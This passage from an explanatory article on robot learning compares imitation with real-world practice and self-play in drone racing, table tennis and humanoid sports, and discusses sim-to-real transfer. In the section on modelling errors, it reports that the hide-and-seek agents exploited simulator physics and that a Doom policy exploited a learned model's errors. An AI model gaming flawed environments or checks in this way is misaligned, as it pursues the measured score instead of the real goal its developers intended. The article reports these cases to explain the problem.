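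Recording people without a robot is faster than recording them operating one by remote control. *SEED-UMI* (2026) reports that one operator inserted an AirPods case successfully 52 times in 30 minutes with a device worn on the hand, and 18 times by remote control. But the recordings have to suit the robot's body. In *FOMI*, recording without a robot was about twice as fast, yet a policy trained on 25 remote-control demonstrations succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 42% for one trained on 25 demonstrations made without the robot. Using about 50 demonstrations without the robot, which took as long to record as the 25 by remote control, raised the success rate only to 59%.

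That disadvantage may not last. In *SEED-UMI*, policies trained on the faster recordings and then adjusted with matched robot data succeeded 70.0% of the time, close to the 71.7% for remote control. *TouchBridge* (2026) also found a small gap, 72.5% versus 77.5%, using recordings of people converted for the robot.

Other methods make copied policies faster. *SAIL* (2025) aims to run them faster than the demonstrations. *SpeedTuning* (2026) keeps the copied policy and uses reinforcement learning only to decide how fast to run it. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) changes the timing of remote-control recordings to match the tempo of people using handheld grippers. With this last method, the robot can move faster than its original demonstrations just by moving more like a person who isn't using remote control.

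A robot can therefore outperform the people who operated it without outperforming those same people working by hand. Claims of "superhuman" speed need a comparison with people working by hand.

### Practice on real robots without an opponent

HIL-SERL, a system built by Luo and colleagues, goes beyond its demonstrations through reinforcement learning on a physical robot. An operator first collects examples of success and failure to train a success detector, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then starts to practise and receives a reward when the detector detects success, discounted so that quicker success earns more. On most tasks, a person can take over with a small joystick-like device when the robot gets stuck, and training also uses these corrections.

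Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation on assembly and other manipulation tasks. For most tasks, the policy trained by imitation had the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable amount of human correction. The table shows results for some of the tasks.

| Task | Success after copying | Success after practice | Time after copying | Time after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
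| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

The robot succeeded in all 100 trials on each of these tasks. It also learned to knock a chosen block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, raising its success rate from 8% to 100%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6 hours.

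These results are strong evidence that practice can make a robot perform much better than one that only imitates the same human data. They are weaker evidence that the robot outperforms people, because Luo and colleagues call their robot's speed superhuman but compare its times here with those of policies trained by imitation.

The robot also needed human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks that Luo and colleagues tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object in 100% of attempts, inserted the memory card in 48% and never assembled the dashboard. In these experiments, the demonstrations and corrections got the robot to the point where practice could help, and they did not cap its skill.

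Lei and colleagues built on this approach in RL-100, which they tested on eight tasks, including folding towels, folding boxes and putting oranges in a juicer. For each task, the robot first copied an average of 126 demonstrations, then made an average of 975 attempts over about 12 hours. In most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which gave it a reward of 1. For pushing a T-shaped block into a slot, the reward instead depended on how far the block was from its correct position, with penalties for letting it sit still and for jerky movements.

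The better of the two imitation policies succeeded 67.8% of the time on average. Training on batches of the robot's own attempts raised this to 91.8%, and a final period of live practice raised it to 100%. Two versions of the final policy together succeeded in all 1,000 test trials. On most tasks each version had only 50 trials, so a perfect result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, where one version succeeded in all 250 trials. A juicing robot also served visitors in a shopping centre for about seven hours without a failure.

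RL-100 includes two direct comparisons with people. The robot pushed the T-shaped block into its slot 20 times in the time it took the expert who had recorded the demonstrations to do it 17 times and a novice to do it 13 times. Both people controlled the robot remotely. Someone using their hands could presumably pick up the block and place it much faster, so the comparison shows only that the robot outperformed its teacher when the teacher was working by remote control.

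In the other comparison, the robot pushed a small curling stone at six pins and succeeded in all 25 attempts. Five people succeeded in 14 of 25 (56%). It is unclear whether they pushed the stone by hand or how much practice they had. They may have been easy to beat, because the better copied policy had already succeeded in 40 of 50 trials (80%).

Later work has extended this kind of practice to larger models. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general robot model trained on many demonstrations, adapts it to the task with a few more, and then freezes it. A small network learns to adjust the movements the model outputs. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and training also penalises large changes to the model's movements. In minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot became up to three times faster at the hardest parts of four tasks, such as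 fastening a zip tie. Success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On some tasks the robot was faster than people operating it by remote control.

Humanoids have improved in a similar way. In *ROVE*, repeated rounds of attempts and human corrections raised success from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and continues with practice and corrections. RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for learning from labelled attempts, also improves a policy learned by imitation without using an opponent.

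### Whether passing the ceiling requires self-play

A policy that faithfully reproduces its data cannot exceed the skill shown in that data, but this limit often reflects what people can record, which may be far below what they can do. Robots have exceeded this limit on assembly and household tasks without self-play. They had demonstrations to start from, a way to recognise success and time to practise.

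Self-play might still matter for further improvement. Once a robot inserts a memory card successfully every time, it can only get faster, which is enough for that task. A football robot, however, needs opponents that keep improving, which self-play can provide.

The robots in these experiments also stayed fairly close to what people had shown them. Luo and colleagues found that their robot's movements became concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections, and Xu and colleagues keep the robot near the copied model's output. Staying close makes practice on expensive hardware manageable, but it may prevent the robot from finding a completely different and better technique. A simulator allows wider exploration, which is a reason to practise there, with or without an opponent.

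## How the robots that beat people were trained

Physical robots have beaten skilled people at drone racing and table tennis. Their engineers gave them little or no reward for winning, and two of the three strongest systems, Swift and Ace, learned without playing against copies of themselves. AlphaGo Zero's method should still be easier to apply to these sports than to most physical work, because their rules decide who wins.

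### Racing alone

In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from the drone. Swift, an autonomous system that a robotics group at the University of Zurich described in *Nature* in 2023, also used an onboard camera to track the course. It won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots.

Swift practised alone in a simulator, without recordings of human pilots. The main part of its reward at each step was its progress towards the next gate:

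progress = (distance to the gate one step earlier) − (distance now)

Smaller terms in the reward encouraged the drone to keep the gate in view and penalised crashes and jerky commands. Before discounting, the rewards for progress between two gates add up to the same distance however long the drone takes, so flying faster earns the drone more only because later rewards are discounted. If the next gate is 20 metres away and the discount factor γ is 0.985, a drone flying at a steady speed collects a discounted total of about 14.1 if it arrives in 50 steps and about 10.4 if it takes 100.

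Unlike a Go player, a drone racing one opponent has a measure it can improve alone, its lap time, and the opponent hardly affects it. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) point out that once a drone is ahead of its only opponent, the risk of a collision almost disappears. They note that Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed.

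### Table tennis, one shot at a time

A table tennis robot has to respond to its opponent, who decides where the next ball goes. To train its 2024 robot, Google DeepMind recorded the position, speed and spin of balls in human play, then used a simulator to launch similar balls at the robot. After each round of training, people played against the real robot, and the team added their shots to the recordings. The robot won 13 of 29 matches. It beat all the beginners, just over half of the intermediate players and none of the advanced ones.

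Sony AI built a stronger robot called Ace, described in *Nature* in April 2026. Ace is an arm with eight joints and a racket. Sony AI trained its policy on single shots in simulation, with separate rewards for missing the ball, hitting it and returning it. According to the project's website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the simulated shots started from moments in recorded human play. For serves, the team started from human tosses and had experts vet the results.

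The recordings determined only which balls Ace faced, so Ace was free to find its own strokes. Nature Asia reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player, said he had never thought one of Ace's shots was possible.

A critic, or value function, guided the policy's practice. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of sensor readings it would have in a real match. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, recalls in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that he did not expect this to work on a physical robot. But the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without being told how.

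In the same article, Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, says that "the robot plays against itself to improve". This is hard to reconcile with the team's *Nature* paper, in which the policy practised one shot at a time without an opponent. He may have meant only that the robot practises in simulation without people.

The team says in its paper that it could not make winning the objective without a model of human behaviour. To determine whether a shot wins the point, a simulator would have to predict how a person would respond. A copy of Ace could stand in for the person, but it would react faster than any human and reach for the ball differently. A policy that practised against such a copy might learn shots that are hard for robots to return but easy for people.

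Increasingly strong human opponents helped to improve Ace. The team used data from Ace's matches to improve the simulator, and training in the better simulator allowed the robot to compete with stronger players. Those players hit faster balls with more spin, which gave the team new data. Guilherme Maeda, who evaluates the system, says opponents sometimes reveal flaws that nobody had noticed.

### How Ace did against people

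In April 2025, Ace played under the sport's official rules with licensed umpires. It won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, winning one of seven games. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace's serves won 16 points outright against the elite players, whose own serves won 8. Ace also returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. Balls in expert play can spin more than twice as fast.

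Ace played more matches after the team submitted the paper. In December 2025, it faced four new players and beat both of the elite players and one of the two professionals. In March 2026, it faced three more professionals and, in Sony AI's words, defeated all three "at least once", which doesn't show how many matches it lost to them. Sony AI also lists two elite players who had faced Ace before and returned in December, but the announcement gives no results for them.

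Ace can beat some professionals, although Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says some people are still better. Its strength comes partly from its equipment. Nine cameras track the ball's position, and three other camera systems measure its spin. Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres before Ace responds and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, before the player does.

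So far, Ace has mostly learned individual strokes, and Stone sees room for improvement in tactics and strategy. Ace also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to step back. The team did not intend this habit and dislikes it because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. A policy trained by playing complete points might learn when to wait, but only if the simulated opponent punishes early hitting as a good human player would.

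### League play among racing drones

The Zurich group returned to drone racing, this time with up to four drones at once. Drones that learned the fastest route alone tend to reach the same gate at the same moment. In simulated races between four copies of a policy trained alone, drones collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

To prevent such collisions, Geles and colleagues used league play, in which a policy practises against opponents from several sources. Each simulated race has one learning drone and three opponents. The opponents have a 75% chance of being earlier copies of the learning policy, which the program saves every 100 updates. The chance of choosing copy number k is proportional to k^0.9, so the 55th copy is about 37 times as likely to appear as the first. The policy therefore faces increasingly good opponents but still encounters its old mistakes.

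Otherwise, the opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four trained alone for speed and ignore other drones. The other 16 are snapshots of four policies that learned by racing each other, saved at different stages of their training.

The policy learns to race before it learns to avoid opponents. At first, the opponents are invisible and it can fly straight through them, and the gates are twice their normal size. Once the policy can race alone, the opponents become visible and solid, and the gates shrink. Training takes about 27 hours on one graphics processor and runs for 200 million steps. At 50 steps per second, this is about 46 days of flight, compared with 140 years of simulated play for Skild AI's football robot.

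At each step until a race ends, the reward is

r = progress − turning penalty − proximity penalty + rank bonus

In a race with N drones, the rank bonus per step is 0.01 × (N − rank + 1)/N. In a race of four, the leader gets 0.01 and the last drone gets 0.0025. A drone completes a 75-metre lap in about 5 seconds, so it moves roughly 0.3 metres per step and earns about 0.3 for progress if it flies straight towards the gate. Moving from last place to first adds 0.0075 per step, about a fortieth as much, so the drone's reward comes almost entirely from flying fast.

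The proximity penalty applies when another drone comes within 20 centimetres. With speed v in metres per second and a distance of x centimetres to the other drone, it is

(0.01v + 1) × exp(−7(x − 10)/10)

At 15 metres per second, this penalty is about 0.03 per step at a distance of 15 centimetres and 0.57 at 11 centimetres, more than the drone's reward for progress. A collision brings a further penalty and usually ends the race for that drone, so it also misses the reward for any further progress.

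Geles and colleagues trained their drones to avoid collisions through self-play, with a reward that penalised coming too close to another drone. Self-play gave the policy practice at avoiding other drones, and the penalties reinforced that behaviour. They say the drones learn safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints", which is true in the sense that no separate program overrides the policy when another drone comes close.

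### Safety rather than speed

The drones raced against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced against Swift. The percentages in the table are the average share of the three laps that a pilot completed before finishing or crashing.

| Race | League policy | Schaepper | Best time, league policy | Best time, Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% | 16.065 s | 17.109 s |
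| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53% | 16.280 s | 17.087 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% | 16.639 s | 25.776 s |

The policy was faster than Schaepper in every kind of race, but much of its roughly one-second lead on the first lap came from the start. In the time trials, the drone's best first lap was 5.540 seconds and Schaepper's was 6.627. When they passed the first gate already at speed, the drone's best lap was 5.10 seconds and Schaepper's was 5.19. The autonomous drones started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a podium.

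The autonomous drones also had better information than Schaepper. Forty-two cameras around the hall measured the position of every drone up to 400 times per second, while he had only the video from his own drone. Swift's victories were more impressive in this respect because it relied on its onboard sensors.

The 53% comes from five races with one pilot. Schaepper completed all ten of his time trials, so he could fly the course safely when nobody was ahead of him. He said that falling behind early forces human pilots to take greater risks, and the flight recordings fit this. The policy flew cautiously whether it was ahead or behind, perhaps because the rank bonus did little to encourage risk. A stronger reward for winning might have made it race more like Schaepper.

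Geles and colleagues simulated 64,000 races between policies trained in different ways to find out what practice with opponents contributed. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to complete most of their races. Policies trained through league play were almost as fast, at 4.96 seconds, and had the highest completion rate. Policies trained only against earlier copies of themselves took 5.06 seconds per lap and completed about 80% of the race.

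Policies trained alone also took first place most often, despite their crashes. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these policies may be the better choice if only first place counts. In these races, league play made the drones much safer, but they did not fly faster or win more often.

In separate races between copies of the same policy, with up to eight drones, the average crash rate was 23% for policies trained with league play and 78% for policies trained alone. Some of this difference may come from the proximity penalty, which a drone that trains alone never incurs. The effect of the choice of opponents is clearer among policies that all trained with other drones. Four policies that had always trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of the race when each flew with copies of itself. They had apparently learned to fly with particular partners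 rather than to avoid other drones in general.

League play reached about 90% with four copies in the race. With eight copies, more than in any training race, it still completed 56% of the race on average.

### Rewarding the lead

Drones can also learn to race with a reward that depends much more on being ahead. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones to race each other with no reward for progress between gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead and 5 for passing it while behind. The first to complete a lap earned another 50. Drones also received small penalties for crashing and for commanding fast turns.

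On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 points before penalties, and one that follows earns 30. The follower's points matter early in training because they reward a drone for learning the course even if it never gets ahead. This makes the reward more informative than AlphaGo Zero's, which came only at the end of each game.

The two drones learned at the same time, so each faced an opponent that kept improving. This was not strictly self-play, because the drones had separate networks.

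Pasumarti and colleagues compared four training methods, using either one drone or two and rewarding either leading or progress. Pairs trained with the progress reward also earned a reward for overtaking. Training two drones with the reward for leading worked better than the usual method of training one with the progress reward, especially on tracks with obstacles. These pairs learned to fly fast, overtake and block each other without direct rewards for those skills. Their policies also transferred more reliably to real drones than policies trained the usual way, even though both methods used the same simulator.

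Progress rewards can discourage a robot from taking a necessary detour around an obstacle. Suppose a drone is 5 metres from a gate but has to back away by 1 metre to get around a wall. Backing away earns a progress reward of −1, which the drone recovers only if it then finds the way round. Until the policy has found the whole detour, training teaches it not to back away. A reward for passing the gate does not penalise the detour.

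The reward for leading encourages drones to fly fast because they can lose points to a faster rival. A drone that flies alone is always in the lead and earns the same points per gate at any speed, although discounting and the flight's time limit still give it some reason to hurry.

This study is the best evidence here that a reward based mainly on competition can teach a physical robot both control and tactics. But the drones weighed 32 grams, flew on tracks at most 8 metres long and did not race against people. Geles and colleagues cite the study but do not include its reward in their comparison. Their system beat a champion on a larger course without obstacles, where the drawbacks of a progress reward matter less.

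### Humanoids that play football, box and play tennis

Drones can start learning to race almost at once, whereas a humanoid first has to learn to stay on its feet. In work published in 2024, DeepMind trained small humanoids to play one-on-one football in stages. It first trained one policy to get up from the floor and another to score against a weak opponent, then combined the two in a single policy that practised against earlier copies of itself. The robots were rewarded for scoring goals, with additional shaping rewards for behaviour such as moving the ball towards the goal and staying upright. They walked, turned and kicked much faster than with a hand-written controller, but they did not play against people.

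In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on human data to teach a humanoid to box. They recorded professional boxers with motion capture and added mirror images to double the data to about 30 minutes. One policy learned to reproduce the movements. The researchers then compressed the movements into 32 numbers that a second policy could vary to produce different punches, steps and guards. Choosing these numbers is much safer than choosing the angles of 29 joints directly, since most combinations of angles make the robot fall.

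The second policy started by training against a stationary opponent, with rewards for facing it, approaching it and landing punches. Two boxers then trained against each other, each facing a mixture of the other's latest behaviour and average past behaviour. Throughout, a further reward encouraged movements like those of the professionals.

Yin and colleagues also tested how much training against a changing opponent helped, a comparison that is missing for Skild AI's football robot. In simulation, the final policy won 95% of its bouts against the policy from the end of the warm-up, and 84% against one trained against a fixed opponent. Training against a changing opponent therefore added a great deal to the skills learned from human recordings. A policy that skipped the warm-up landed almost no punches, and one that controlled the joints directly, without the human movements, lost every bout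 to the final policy.

However, all these win rates come from simulation, where a boxer loses as soon as any part of its body except its feet touches the ground. Yin and colleagues also ran the policies on two real humanoids but report no win rates for them. The robots stayed stable while they boxed, but neither fought a person.

Recordings of human movement can help even when the people are not experts. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded five hours of movement from five amateur tennis players. The recordings contain separate strokes and steps, not complete matches, and their wrist movements are too inaccurate to copy. The policy, LATENT, learned to combine the movements and to control the racket wrist on its own. A limit on how far it could depart from the recorded movements kept it from jerking between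 them.

LATENT practised returning simulated balls to a target, without an opponent. Its reward had 25 terms. A successful hit had a weight of 200, landing the ball 30, and missing the ball or falling over −200. Other terms covered smooth movement, strain on the wrist and clearing the net. A policy trained without human movements failed to learn the task.

In 20 rallies with people, the real robot returned 91% of forehands and 78% of backhands into the court, or 17 of 20 balls overall. This measures its ability to keep a rally going, not to win points. Zhang and colleagues say that the task still differs from a real match, and that reaching a professional level may require training with several players.

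### The reward, the opponents and the human data

These sports all have scores, but the engineers usually replaced or supplemented the score with a reward that was easier to learn from. A kitchen robot would also need a substitute reward, but its engineers would have no match results to check whether that reward had led to the right behaviour.

The robots that beat skilled people learned mainly from progress around a course or from returning single shots. Ace's training used human recordings as a source of practice balls, not as movements to copy. The humanoids depended much more on human movements or hand-designed stages, and none has yet beaten a person in a match.

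| System | Main reward | Practice against copies of itself | Human data or help | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift drone (2023) | Progress towards the next gate | No | No recordings of pilots | Won 15 of 25 races against three champions |
| DeepMind table tennis robot (2024) | Returning balls | No | Balls from human play | Won 13 of 29 matches, none against advanced players |
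| DeepMind football robots (2024) | Goals and shaping rewards | Yes, after separate training in getting up and scoring | No recordings of players | No matches against people |
| Two-drone study (2025) | Leading at gates and laps | No, two separate policies trained together | No recordings of pilots | No races against people |
| Ace (2026) | Hitting and returning single shots | No | Balls and tosses from people, serves vetted by experts | Won 3 of 5 matches against elite players and lost 2 of 2 against professionals in April 2025; later beat four professionals at least once |
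| Zurich league drones (2026) | Progress, with a small bonus for rank and penalties for coming close | Yes, along with a pool of other policies | No recordings of pilots | Finished ahead of a champion in nearly every race |
| RoboStriker boxing (2026) | Punches and position in the warm-up, then the contest itself, with a reward for human-like style | Two boxers trained together, facing each other's current and past behaviour | Motion capture of professional boxers | No bouts against people |
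| LATENT tennis (2026) | Hitting and landing the ball, among 25 terms | No | Five hours of movement from five amateurs | Returned 17 of 20 balls in rallies, played no matches |

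## Whether winning in the simulator carries over to the real world

AlphaGo Zero practised with the exact rules of Go, but a robot's simulator only approximates the real world. Swift, Ace and the Zurich drones show that skills learned in simulation can work on a real machine. However, a policy that wins in simulation may still lose in reality because the physics is different or because real opponents play in ways that the training opponents did not.

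Vandergrift, Elelimy and White argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) that researchers often confuse two uses of a simulator. Some want to solve the simulator itself, as DeepMind did with Go. They can run a thousand copies, jump back to any earlier position and keep the best policy they find. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for a real system in which a program will have to learn. There is only one copy of the real system, nobody can rewind it, and mistakes during learning have real consequences. Results that rely on the simulator's shortcuts can therefore be misleading about how well a method would learn in the real system. In one of the paper's experiments, a method that learned a simple video game quickly with 128 parallel copies was much slower with one.

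Vandergrift and colleagues treat sim-to-real transfer as a separate case because the policy does most of its learning before it reaches the real machine. Engineers have good reason to use every shortcut in simulation, and Skild AI's 140 simulated years of football would have been impractical without them. But if the robot later had to keep learning on a real pitch, its progress in the simulator would not reliably predict how fast it would improve there.

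### How a policy profits from a modelling error

Let W_sim(π) be the share of matches that a policy π wins in the simulator, and W_real(π) the share it would win in reality against the same opponents. The difference is the simulator's error for that policy, e(π):

W_sim(π) = W_real(π) + e(π)

Training improves performance in the simulator. It can do this by finding a policy that also plays better in the real world, or one that scores higher only because of the simulator's errors.

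Suppose a football robot has a steady kick that scores 60% of the time, both in simulation and on a real floor. It can also lean far back and kick harder. This scores 75% of the time in simulation, where the floor grips too well, but only 20% on the real floor, where the robot slips. Training favours the leaning kick, so the robot's real scoring rate falls from 60% to 20% while its simulated rate rises. This can happen even if the simulator is accurate for every other movement. Longer training makes the problem more likely because the robot tries more movements. The error is in the simulator, not the reward, since people do want the robot to score goals.

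*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which trained two teams by self-play in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the room.

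The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let a player push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a player that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too.

The hiders also found errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from AI training, describes an early version in which the playing area had no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In a later version, they forced ramps through the wall by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, which left the seekers without ramps.

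Self-play did not correct the error that made box-riding possible. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, so they learned to defend against a move that would not work in a real room. When both sides train in the same faulty physics, one side can learn to counter the other's exploits even though they work only in the simulator.

A simulator that is itself a neural network can have similar flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018, in which a network learned to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom. A policy trained inside this network found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or put out their fireballs as they formed. These movements did not work in the real game because they relied on the network's wrong predictions in situations unlike those it had learned from.

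### Measuring the real machine

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot and its surroundings, then set the simulator to match. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes how DeepMind's team measured the softness, slip and friction of the rubber on their robot's paddle. They chose the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints by trying many values and keeping those that transferred best. One set of values for the rubber was not enough, so the simulator switched between two, depending on whether the ball had topspin or backspin.

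Even then, the real robot hit balls past the far end of the table. To compensate for an error that remained in the simulator, the team changed the robot's strokes by adding rewards for the height of the ball over the net and the angle of one joint at contact.

Some parts of a machine, such as its motors, are hard to describe with a few numbers. Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, built a robot for KLASK, a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnet under the board to slide a striker and knock a ball into the other player's goal. The usual idealised motor model did not behave enough like the real motors, which have friction, delay and limited acceleration. The researchers sent varied commands to the real motors and recorded the resulting speeds. They trained a small network to predict the next speed from the last ten steps (0.2 seconds) of commands and speeds,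 then used it in the simulator instead. Its predictions were off by about 0.013 metres per second on average, for commands of up to 0.7 metres per second. The recordings were short, about 12.5 minutes according to the main text and about 23 according to the appendix.

### Randomising what remains uncertain

Engineers can't measure every physical property, and some change from day to day. With domain randomisation, they set properties such as friction or the ball's weight at random for each simulated attempt, so the policy has to do well on average over the whole range of values.

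In the football example, suppose half the simulated floors grip well and half are as slippery as the real one. The steady kick still scores 60% of the time. The leaning kick scores 75% on the floors that grip and 20% on the slippery ones, an average of 47.5%, so the robot now learns the steady kick. On a real floor that gripped well, it would score less often than with the leaning kick. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, warn that too much randomisation can make a policy too cautious to do its task. They also point out that the number of things to randomise grows with the number of robots.

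Randomisation helps only if the range includes something close to reality. Ramachandran and colleagues tried it with idealised motors, and the policies failed immediately on the real machine because its motors could not carry out the commands. They list ranges for friction, bounce and the weight of the ball, but none for the motors. When they used a learned motor model instead, the policy transferred even without randomisation.

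A policy also needs practice with imperfect information, because a real robot estimates the ball's position from camera images that are slightly out of date. Engineers therefore add random errors to the simulated readings and deliver them a few steps late. At 50 steps per second, a two-step delay is 40 milliseconds, in which a ball moving at 5 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. A policy trained without the delay would swing at where the ball had been. Commands can also fail or take effect late, and Zhao and colleagues imitated this by randomly replacing 30% of their robots' actions with an instruction to stop.

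### Correcting the simulator with match data

Once a robot is playing real matches, engineers can compare the results with the simulator's predictions. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Sony AI's table tennis robot. It uses recordings from 277 games, which contain almost 58,000 stretches of ball flight, 25,000 bounces on the table and 11,000 hits by the robot's racket.

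A common older model uses constant coefficients for air resistance and for the sideways or vertical force that spin produces, but in the improved simulator both vary with the ball's speed and spin. The bounce off the table also depends on speed, because a ball buckles when it lands hard. The ball keeps about 96% of its vertical speed when it comes down at 1 metre per second, but only about 88% at 5 metres per second.

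Contact with the racket was harder to model. The researchers fitted a formula to the recorded hits and trained a network to predict the formula's remaining errors. The network's correction fades out for hits unlike those in the recordings, where its predictions would be least reliable. This also makes training less likely to produce a strategy that works only because of the network's errors.

To test the result, Conti and colleagues simulated each shot from just before the racket hit the ball and compared the predicted landing point with the real one. The median error was 15 centimetres, down from 37 centimetres with a standard model from 2011. They describe this as the difference between just getting the ball back and being able to aim at part of the table. In a quarter of cases, the error was still about 25 centimetres or more. Most of the error came from the racket. The predicted flight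 path was typically less than a centimetre off, but hits near the racket's edge or the raised logo on its rubber were much harder to predict.

The 59% reduction is relative to the 2011 model. Compared with the simulator used for Ace's published matches, the new model reduced the median flight error by only 16%, from 9.7 to 8.1 millimetres, though it improved racket contact much more.

Conti and colleagues say that competition makes accuracy more important, because an opponent can exploit any kind of shot the simulator gets wrong. A robot that trained with the wrong bounce for heavy backspin will keep mishitting those balls, and a skilled player who notices will keep playing them. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often players did it. The claim also has an exception, since the paper says that errors in air resistance at low speeds affect the ball too little to exploit.

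### Starting from states that the simulator missed

Engineers can also use data from a more realistic setting without correcting the simulator's physics. Zhao and colleagues trained small vehicles that move blocks and ramps to build structures. In their fast training simulator, every robot finished its action at the same time. Real robots take different amounts of time to turn, drive and lift, so they soon end up in arrangements that the policy was never trained on.

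The researchers ran the trained policy in a slower, more realistic simulator and recorded the situations it reached. They then trained it again in the fast simulator, starting some attempts from those situations. The fast simulator's physics was still wrong, but the policy had practised recovering from the kinds of situations that the errors produce.

| Training method | Building letters, fast simulator | Building letters, realistic simulator | Two-team contest, realistic simulator |
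|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97% | 47% | 43% |
| With random stops | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| With recorded starting states | 98% | 67% | 53% |
| With both | 99% | 77% | 67% |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the starting states improved transfer to the real world by 20%. That figure is the rise from 47% to 67% in the letter-building task, measured in the more realistic simulator, not on physical robots. They say they call this a sim-to-real gap for simplicity. Each percentage for that simulator comes from 30 attempts, so the gain is six extra successes. In the contest, the success rate combines both teams' wins, so it measures how often either team finished building, not how well one team would play against a new opponent.

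The physical robots reproduced some tactics from the simulator, such as driving into their opponents' area and raising a block to obstruct them. But the paper gives no success rates for the physical robots. Its clearest number, the standard policy's fall from 97% to 47%, comes from before any real robot was involved.

### Cloth, liquids, clutter and people

A table tennis simulator can describe the ball's motion with nine numbers, three each for position, velocity and spin. A towel represented as a grid of 50 by 50 points, each with a position and a velocity, takes 15,000. Simulators can also represent liquids as large numbers of particles. But a simulated towel that looks right may still slip or fold differently from a real one, and training could produce moves that work only in the simulator.

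Contact was the hardest part of table tennis to simulate, and clutter creates many more contacts. Ten objects in a sink can touch in up to 45 pairs, and the friction between a wet plate and a greasy pan may change from day to day. People are even harder to simulate because a simulated person has to both move and respond to the robot, a problem Sony AI already faced in table tennis.

The table tennis, KLASK and craft-robot studies did not test any of these, so their results do not show how well skills learned in a simulated kitchen would transfer to a real one. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot and Lei and colleagues' towel-folding robot both improved by practising on real cloth. This avoids the need for an accurate cloth simulator, but it also rules out running the thousands of simultaneous copies that make long self-play possible.

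### Opponents that training did not produce

More accurate physics in the simulator does not help a robot that meets an unfamiliar style of play. In self-play, a policy practises only against strategies that its own training has produced, and training can cycle through the same strategies repeatedly, as it can with bluffing in Stratego.

Suppose a football robot can rush at the ball, dribble or shoot from a distance. Rushing usually beats dribbling because the rusher takes the ball. Dribbling beats shooting because the shooter rarely gets the ball. Shooting beats rushing because the rusher leaves its goal open. The table gives invented win rates for these three styles and for an all-rounder that is moderately good against each.

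| Policy | Against rusher | Against dribbler | Against shooter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Dribbler | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Shooter | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the robot trains only against its latest policy, a rusher replaces the dribbler, a shooter replaces the rusher, and a dribbler replaces the shooter. Each new policy beats the previous one 80% of the time, which looks like steady progress, but after three rounds the robot is back where it started. Training never settles on the all-rounder because, against any single opponent, some specialist wins more often than the all-rounder does.

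Training against a pool of past opponents favors the all-rounder instead. If the policy faces all three specialists equally often, each specialist averages a 50% win rate and the all-rounder averages 60%. The pool also shows when a policy can no longer beat a style it used to beat.

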